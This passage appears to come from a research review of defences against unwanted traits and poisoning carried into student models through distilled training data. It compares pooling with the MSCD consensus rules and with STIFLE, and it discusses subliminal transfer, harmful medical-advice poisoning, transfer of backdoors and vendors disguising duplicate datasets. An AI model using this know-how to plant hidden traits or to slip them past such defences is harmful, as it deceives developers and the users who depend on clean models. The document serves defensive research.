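*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports two ways of weakening an unwanted animal preference when distilling maths skills. One was to use fewer distinct examples and repeat them more often. The other was to replace some of the teacher's data with the student's own text, which also reduced the gain in maths. Research on deliberate data poisoning suggests that the number of harmful examples can matter more than their share of the data, so a low percentage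 does not guarantee safety.

### Students trained on pooled data

Narang and colleagues trained students on pooled data as a baseline for their consensus method. In the subliminal version, each of two sources combined number lists with ordinary answers that ended in a joke. Qwen3-8B wrote one set of lists under a prompt about pandas and the other under a prompt about eagles, and a filter removed any mention of the animals. The student trained on the pooled data learned to end its answers with a joke, but it also kept more of the two animal preferences than a student trained on the teachers' consensus.

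So pooling did worse than consensus at removing the preferences, but this comparison doesn't measure how much pooling weakened them. That requires comparing the pooled student with students trained on each source alone, and even then a weak preference could have other explanations. Nief and colleagues found that a preference for eagles transferred poorly to a similar Qwen model with rank-8 adapters, the rank that Narang and colleagues used. They also found that regenerating the lists with a new random seed changed the strength of transfer much more than repeating the training did. Narang and colleagues' uncertainty estimates don't include variation between newly generated datasets.

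Their medical experiment allows a clearer comparison because it includes the single-source results. The harmful advice was plainly visible in the training data, so the experiment does not test subliminal learning. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Three teachers trained on bad answers to 7,049 medical prompts, and three others trained on safe answers to the same prompts. The pooled students trained on both kinds of answer in different proportions.

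In the table, an "exposure" is one appearance of a bad answer during training, so an answer that appears three times counts as three exposures. The last column is calculated from the single-source results and does not come from the paper. It gives the number of bad answers expected if the pooled student behaved exactly like a weighted average of the two kinds of teacher.

| Training data | Exposures to bad answers | Bad answers out of 80 | Expected from averaging |
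|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 1 | – |
| Safe answers only, three teachers | 0 | 2, 3 and 5 | – |
| Pooled, one part bad to three parts safe | 10,574 | 17 | 13 |
| Pooled, equal parts | 21,147 | 19 | 23 |
| Pooled, three parts bad to one part safe | 31,720 | 34 | 33 |
| Bad answers only, three teachers | 21,147 each | 39, 44 and 46 | – |

The pooled students came close to the average, so the harm fell roughly in proportion to the share of bad data. But even when only a quarter of the medical data was bad, the student gave bad advice 21% of the time (95% interval 9% to 36%), compared with about 1% for the base model. The estimates are imprecise because the 80 answers came from only 16 questions, so the relationship between the share of bad data and the rate of bad advice could still be moderately curved.

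The equal pool helps to separate the effect of the share of bad answers in training from the effect of their number. Its student had exactly as many exposures to bad answers as each bad teacher had, and as many again to safe ones, but gave fewer than half as many bad answers as those teachers did. The student of the pool with three parts bad to one part safe had 50% more exposures to bad answers than a single bad teacher had, yet it also gave fewer bad answers than a bad teacher did. Here the share seems to have mattered more than the number.

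That conclusion may not extend to neutral data. The safe answers responded to the same prompts as the bad ones, so they taught the student what to write instead. Recipes or code would have lowered the share of bad answers just as much without correcting any of them. The three bad teachers also weren't independent sources, because they had all trained on the same answers and differed only in their random seeds.

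In the same experiment, every source included the same examples of working out what a user wants from a short request, and pooling preserved this skill. The three pooled students did this correctly for 306 to 311 of 360 requests, almost the same as the 307 to 314 for the single-source teachers and well above the base model's 237. Pooling did weaken the harmful advice, which only some sources taught. It would presumably have preserved a bad habit that all the sources taught.

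The share of bad data alone isn't enough to predict the outcome when the training set-up changes. Narang and colleagues also pooled six sources, five with bad medical advice and one with safe advice, and added joke examples to all of them. The student gave bad advice in only 28 of 320 answers, or 9%. Both experiments used the same base model and the same 16 medical questions, but the six-source student had smaller adapters and a lower learning rate, and about 30% of its data was joke examples. Any of these differences could have contributed to the lower rate of bad advice.

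### Pooling different model families

All the pooled sources in these experiments shared a base model. A limited search of preprints found no experiment that pooled data carrying a trait from several model families and measured the trait in the student.

The nearest evidence concerns writing style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model judging which of two answers is better often favours students trained on its own outputs. The paper's score compares how often two judges prefer the same student. If GPT-4o chose its own student's answers 60% of the time and Gemini chose them 40% of the time, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's excess over that average would be 20%. The score is the mean of the two judges' excesses, each measured on the judge's own student. With GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-flash as judges and students trained from Mistral-7B, it averaged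 23.6% over two benchmarks.

Li and colleagues then kept between 10% and 70% of each generator's data and replaced the rest with text by people or various other models, holding the total at 30,000 examples. The judges' favouritism rose steadily with the generator's share of the data, with no clear threshold. This suggests that pooling gradually weakens the mark a generator leaves on a student, even when the two come from different model families. But Li and colleagues attribute the favouritism to features such as style, format and wording, so the result is better evidence about fingerprints than about hidden traits.

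The results for single teachers suggest what a direct test might find. Suppose a Qwen student trains on equal numbers of number lists from owl-loving Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers. If each family links owls with different numbers, as Hadley and Gultepe's hypothesis implies, the student would learn the preference mainly from the Qwen lists, and pooling would dilute the trait even though all three teachers share it. The other two families might still contribute a little, since separately pretrained small models share some of these links. In ordinary prose, where many models have learned the same associations, the three sources could reinforce one another much more.

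A useful experiment would keep the number of lists from the Qwen owl teacher fixed and train three groups of students. The first would train on only those lists, the second would also train on neutral lists from Qwen, and the third would replace the neutral Qwen lists with the same number from other model families. Neutral Qwen lists pull the student back towards its starting probabilities, whereas lists from Llama or Gemma pull it towards those models' probabilities, which could weaken the preference for owls by a different amount. Repeating the experiment with teachers that prefer owls in every family would show whether a shared trait adds up across models without a common base.

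## Training with the sources kept apart

In the pooled medical experiment, harmful behavior learned from only some sources became weaker but didn't disappear. A developer who knows which source each example came from can be stricter by training a separate model on each source and keeping only what those models have in common.

### Multi-Source Consensus Distillation

Narang and colleagues first published this idea as a way to generate answers, in *Inference-Time Consensus for Mitigating Hidden Behaviors from LLM Fine-Tuning*. A later version, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation (MSCD), also trains a student model. It has three steps.

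1. The developer fine-tunes one teacher on each source's data, starting every teacher from the same base model.
2. The teachers answer a set of prompts together. For each token, the software collects every teacher's probabilities for the text so far, combines them using a consensus rule and samples from the result.
3. A fresh copy of the base model trains on these answers.

The developer needs only text from the vendors, so the vendors' generators can be closed commercial models. The finished student needs one computation per token, whereas answering users with the teachers' consensus would require every teacher to run for each token.

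The consensus rule decides what happens when the teachers disagree. Let π₀(v) be the base model's probability for token v in the current context, and πᵢ(v) the probability under teacher i. The *minimum rule* gives each token the score

s(v) = min πᵢ(v),

which is the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and then rescales the scores to add up to one. The *base-relative rule* looks at how far each teacher has moved from the base model, Δᵢ(v) = πᵢ(v) − π₀(v):

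- if every teacher raised the token's probability, s(v) is π₀(v) plus the smallest rise;
- if every teacher lowered it, s(v) is π₀(v) minus the smallest fall;
- otherwise, s(v) is π₀(v).

These scores are rescaled too. Neither rule needs to know which source is bad or what the unwanted trait is.

In the paper's example with three tokens, both teachers raise a but disagree about b and c.

| | a | b | c |
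|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum rule | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

The minimum rule leaves only a, because b and c each have a probability of zero under one teacher. The base-relative rule gives scores of 0.38, 0.30 and 0.60, and dividing these by their sum, 1.28, gives the last row. If a is the wanted behaviour, the minimum rule teaches it much more strongly.

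The base-relative rule does better than the minimum rule when the teachers move every token's probability in opposite directions. For example, with the same base model, one teacher might give the three tokens probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.03, and the other 0.15, 0.05 and 0.80. Each token has become more likely under one teacher and less likely under the other, so the base-relative rule returns the base model's probabilities. The minimum rule gives scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.03, which rescale to 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23. Token a then has nearly four times its probability under the base model, although neither teacher gave it more than 0.15.

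So the minimum rule lets each teacher limit a token's probability only before rescaling. With two teachers, the minimum scores add up to 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the teachers, so rescaling raises the scores more when the teachers disagree more. Suppose one teacher raises a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.50, taking the difference evenly from the other tokens, while the other teacher matches the base model. Averaging the two gives the token a probability of 0.30, the minimum rule gives 0.17, and the base-relative rule gives 0.10.

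### How much the consensus removes

In the subliminal experiment with panda and eagle preferences, the student trained with the base-relative consensus ended 86.17% of its answers with the joke that both sources taught. It named pandas in 103 of 2,000 answers, compared with 92 for the base model, which gives an excess animal preference of 0.55 percentage points. It named eagles slightly less often than the base model. The difference of 11 panda answers is well within sampling error, so the test found no clear sign of either preference, but it covered only one student and one pair of datasets.

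The medical experiment varied the number of bad teachers. The table shows bad answers out of 80, where the untrained base model gave one.

| Bad and safe teachers | Pooled student | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule | Student of base-relative rule | Quorum of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bad, 3 safe | 17 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 bad, 2 safe | 19 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 bad, 1 safe | 34 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 36 |

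The base-relative students stayed close to the base model even when three of the four teachers were bad. They also correctly identified what the user wanted in 311 to 315 of 360 requests, about as often as the pooled students did. They were slightly worse at the other half of that task, extracting details from each request, with F1 scores of 0.71 to 0.72 compared with about 0.75 under the minimum rule.

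The student doesn't always match the consensus it learned from. With five bad medical sources and one safe one, the base-relative consensus gave 5 bad answers out of 320, but its student gave 12. The number of answers ending in a joke fell from 251 for the consensus to 203 for the student. Narang and colleagues caution that they did not run and judge the two in exactly the same way, so distillation may not explain the whole gap.

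They also tried the rules on larger models that they couldn't fine-tune, so they created the teachers with system prompts. On Kimi K2.6, one teacher's prompt mentioned a mild liking for pandas, and the other's mentioned a mild liking for eagles. The teachers named these animals 34 to 41 percentage points more often than the base model did, and the base-relative rule reduced the excess to 1.5 points. This experiment tests the consensus rule at a larger scale, but it doesn't test the training at that scale.

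### When agreement need not be unanimous

Requiring every teacher to agree can discard wanted behaviour. When Narang and colleagues deleted the jokes from one of four sources, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. Their *quorum rule* requires support from only q teachers, scoring each token by the q-th largest of the teachers' probabilities. When q was 3, jokes appeared in 104 of the 128 answers and in 115 of the student's answers. None of the answers began with the words that individual sources had added.

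The lower quorum also lets harm through (last column of the table). Three bad medical teachers meet it by themselves, which led to 36 bad answers out of 80, slightly more than with pooling. A safe q must be larger than the number of sources that teach any one harm, and no larger than the number that teach the benefit. The developer doesn't know the first number, since a developer who did would presumably have removed the bad sources.

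Sources can also fail to agree because they use different wording. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 in 128 answers. Counting similar short continuations as support for one another before applying the rule raised this to 111. That was an easy case, because the software reduced each such continuation to its label before comparing them, and independent vendors would differ in many more ways at once.

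### Are the sources really separate?

MSCD assumes that the developer knows which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the benefit than teach any single harm. Narang and colleagues argue that the second assumption is reasonable because developers check the data they buy for the skill they want, while attackers acting independently would tend to have different aims.

This argument is more convincing for deliberate attacks than for traits that come from a generator by accident. Two honest vendors may use the same model, in which case any trait of that model appears in both datasets. The consensus would then count the trait as confirmed by two sources.

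Vendors may not know that they share a generator. Individuals without verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 resale services that Zhang and colleagues identified, so two vendors could buy from differently named services and receive text from the same model.

How much a shared generator matters depends on how many sources must agree. If all of them must, one source without the trait blocks it, even if all the others share a generator. The danger is greatest when there are two sources or when the developer uses a quorum. With four vendors and a quorum of three, a single model behind three vendors could pass on its trait, just as the three bad medical teachers did.

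Blind attribution could help check for this. The developer would run it on each vendor's dataset separately and, if two datasets came from the same generator, combine them into one source or raise the quorum. If both vendors answered the same prompts, the developer could also compare the datasets without naming the model, by training a classifier to tell their answers apart. High accuracy would show that the datasets differ systematically, while accuracy near chance would be a warning that they might share a generator. This use of attribution is an inference from how the methods work, and Narang and colleagues did not test it.

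There is also good reason not to rely on similarity alone. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) studies a related problem with reports written by AI agents. It proves that nobody can always tell from the reports alone whether they agree because of independent evidence or because they all go back to one source. In its experiments, a method that removed duplicates by comparing reports responded strongly to how the reports were presented and hardly at all to how many original sources there were. When copies were treated as independent, the share of combined estimates whose stated range contained the true value fell from 94.0% to 26.3% as the number of reports from one source rose from 1 to 32.

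A vendor posing as several could also disguise its copies of a dataset. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a defence that looks for fake participants in a shared training project by checking whose contributions are too alike. It worked against identical fakes, but failed once each fake added its own random noise, because their contributions were then less alike than those of the honest hospitals. Paraphrasing each copy of a dataset with a different model might have a similar effect on attribution.

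Sources that share a checkpoint may still need to be kept apart, because their data can carry different traits. Qwen3-8B wrote both the panda and the eagle lists, so an investigator who correctly traced both lists to it and merged them would have turned MSCD back into pooling. A shared checkpoint is still a reason to look more closely at two vendors.

Different generators may also share traits. If every source teaches flattery, neither consensus nor pooling can remove it. Zhao and Zhong found transfer between related traits, which could cause a subtler failure. If a crimson source and a vermilion source both made "red" more likely, consensus would remove the preferences for crimson and vermilion but keep the preference for red, which neither teacher was given.

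### What happens when some labels are wrong

Suppose a merged dataset contains equal numbers of examples from generators A and B. The developer uses an attribution method to sort the examples into one bin per generator, then trains one teacher on each bin. Generator A has a trait that would raise a certain token's probability from π₀ to (1 + d)π₀, while generator B leaves it unchanged. The method puts a fraction e of A's examples in B's bin and the same number of B's examples in A's.

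If the effect on each teacher is proportional to the share of A's data in its bin, the two teachers give the token probabilities of

[1 + (1 − e)d]π₀ and [1 + ed]π₀.

When e is at most one half, the second is no higher than the first, so both consensus rules give the token a score of (1 + ed)π₀. A fraction e of the original lift therefore remains, before any rescaling. If A would double a probability from 0.01 to 0.02 and 10% of its examples end up in the wrong bin, the consensus score is 0.011. Pooling gives 0.015 regardless of how accurately the data could be sorted. At e = 0.5, the sorting is no better than chance, and the consensus score is also 0.015.

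On this calculation, even a mediocre attribution method is useful. Pooling leaves 50% of the lift, while a method that is right 90% of the time would leave 10%. One that is right 63% of the time, about the accuracy Sun and colleagues achieved in separating two sizes of Qwen2.5, would leave 37%. Sorting a merged file depends on the method's accuracy on each document, because investigators can combine evidence across documents only if they already know that the documents come from the same source.

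More sources give some protection. With three bins and unanimous agreement, the trait survives in the consensus only if stray examples reach both of the other bins. If they are spread evenly, each of those two bins receives e/2, and the consensus keeps about e/2 of the lift.

The assumption of proportional effects is the weakest part of this. It roughly fits the pooled medical students, but a hidden trait might behave differently. With 10,000 examples from A, an error rate of 5% puts 500 of them in the wrong bin. If the second teacher needs many more than that before it learns anything, those 500 will do no harm. If a few hundred are enough, it could learn nearly the whole trait from them, and the consensus would then keep the trait.

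Attribution errors are also unlikely to be random, because a method is most likely to confuse examples where the two generators write alike. Nobody seems to have measured whether those examples carry more or less of a trait than the others.

### Several datasets from one teacher

Another method uses the generator's label in nearly the opposite way. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, start with datasets that one teacher generated for different tasks. If the teacher has a preference for owls, that preference should affect a student similarly whatever the task, while the effect of the task itself should vary. Their method, STIFLE, looks for the effect that stays the same across the datasets.

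The developer first fine-tunes a separate adapter on each of m datasets, always from the same base model. Written out as one long list of numbers, the weight update from dataset j is Δⱼ. Let Δ̄ be the average update and S the scatter matrix, which records how the updates vary around that average:

S = (1/m) Σ (Δⱼ − Δ̄)(Δⱼ − Δ̄)ᵀ.

The estimated trait direction û is then S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length one. Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks the directions in which the updates differ a lot and leaves those in which they differ little.

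For example, suppose three updates have components of 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the owl direction, and 4, 1 and 1 along a task-skill direction at right angles to it. The average update has components of 1 for owls and 2 for the skill, so it points mostly along the skill direction. The variances are about 0.0067 and 2. Because the two components are uncorrelated in this example, STIFLE divides each mean by its variance, which gives 150 for owls and 1 for the skill.

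In practice, an update has about 20 million numbers and there are only about nine datasets, so S has no inverse. Egan and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to make it invertible. When the constant is very small, the estimate is close to the part of the average update that all the datasets share.

Their proof that this finds the trait rests on three assumptions.

1. The trait is steadier across datasets than any task skill is. The measure of steadiness is ρ, the variance of a direction's amount divided by the square of its mean. It must be low for the trait and high for the skills.
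2. The amount of the trait in an update is almost uncorrelated with the amounts of the skills.
3. The average update consists almost entirely of the trait and the skills.

If ρ is at most ρ₁ for the trait and at least ρ₂ for the skills, then at most about (ρ₁/ρ₂)² of û's squared length lies outside the trait direction. For example, if the trait's ρ is a tenth of the skills', that share is at most about 1%.

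Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine animal preferences and ten tasks. The tasks included continuing lists of numbers, names or minerals, writing code, solving maths problems and summarising news. For each animal, they computed the direction from nine tasks and used it to correct the adapter from the tenth. In every case, the correction at some strength removed the preference without harming task performance, though they had no suitable performance measure for code.

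A developer who doesn't know the trait can't tell directly which strength is enough, because checking requires asking the model about the trait. STIFLE offers a partial answer. When Egan and colleagues made the correction several times too strong, the model began to name the animal even in reply to unrelated questions, such as ones about capital cities. Such replies could reveal the trait to the developer, who could then test for it. The model's output became incoherent at still higher strengths.

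The experiments used one base model, rank-8 adapters and the same system prompt for every task. They did not cover backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. *Beyond Owls* reports that backdoors can also transfer through unrelated data. A backdoor present in only some of the datasets would not meet the steadiness requirement.

The developer may also want some of what stays the same. If the teacher with the letter-counting skill in *Beyond Owls* had written all the datasets, the student's improvement in counting might be as steady as a preference for owls, and STIFLE could remove the improvement along with any unwanted trait.

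### Why the grouping has to be right

STIFLE doesn't need the generator's name, but it does need datasets from the same generator. Suppose an owl teacher wrote only a share p of the datasets, and the owl direction has an amount of 1 in those and 0 in the rest. Its mean is p and its variance is p(1 − p), so

ρ = (1 − p)/p.

If one of the nine datasets is a stray, ρ is 0.125. If three are, ρ is 0.5, the same as for the task skill in the earlier example, so there would be no basis for treating the preference as a trait. The grouping also has to be correct at the level of the system prompt, because ten datasets from one checkpoint would not be enough if only half of them came from the version prompted to love owls.

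This is also why a developer can't replace varied generators with varied tasks in MSCD. Suppose one teacher that prefers owls generated ten datasets on different subjects, such as minerals and news. If the developer trained a new teacher on each dataset and kept only what these teachers had in common, the consensus would keep the preference for owls and discard the separate skills. Using varied generators with a single task is just as bad in STIFLE. If ten independent vendors all taught the same medical skill, their common direction would be that skill, and STIFLE would remove it.

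In both methods, the developer looks for what several models have in common. Whether to keep or remove it depends on whether the datasets came from different generators or the same one, which the developer can't tell from the weight updates.
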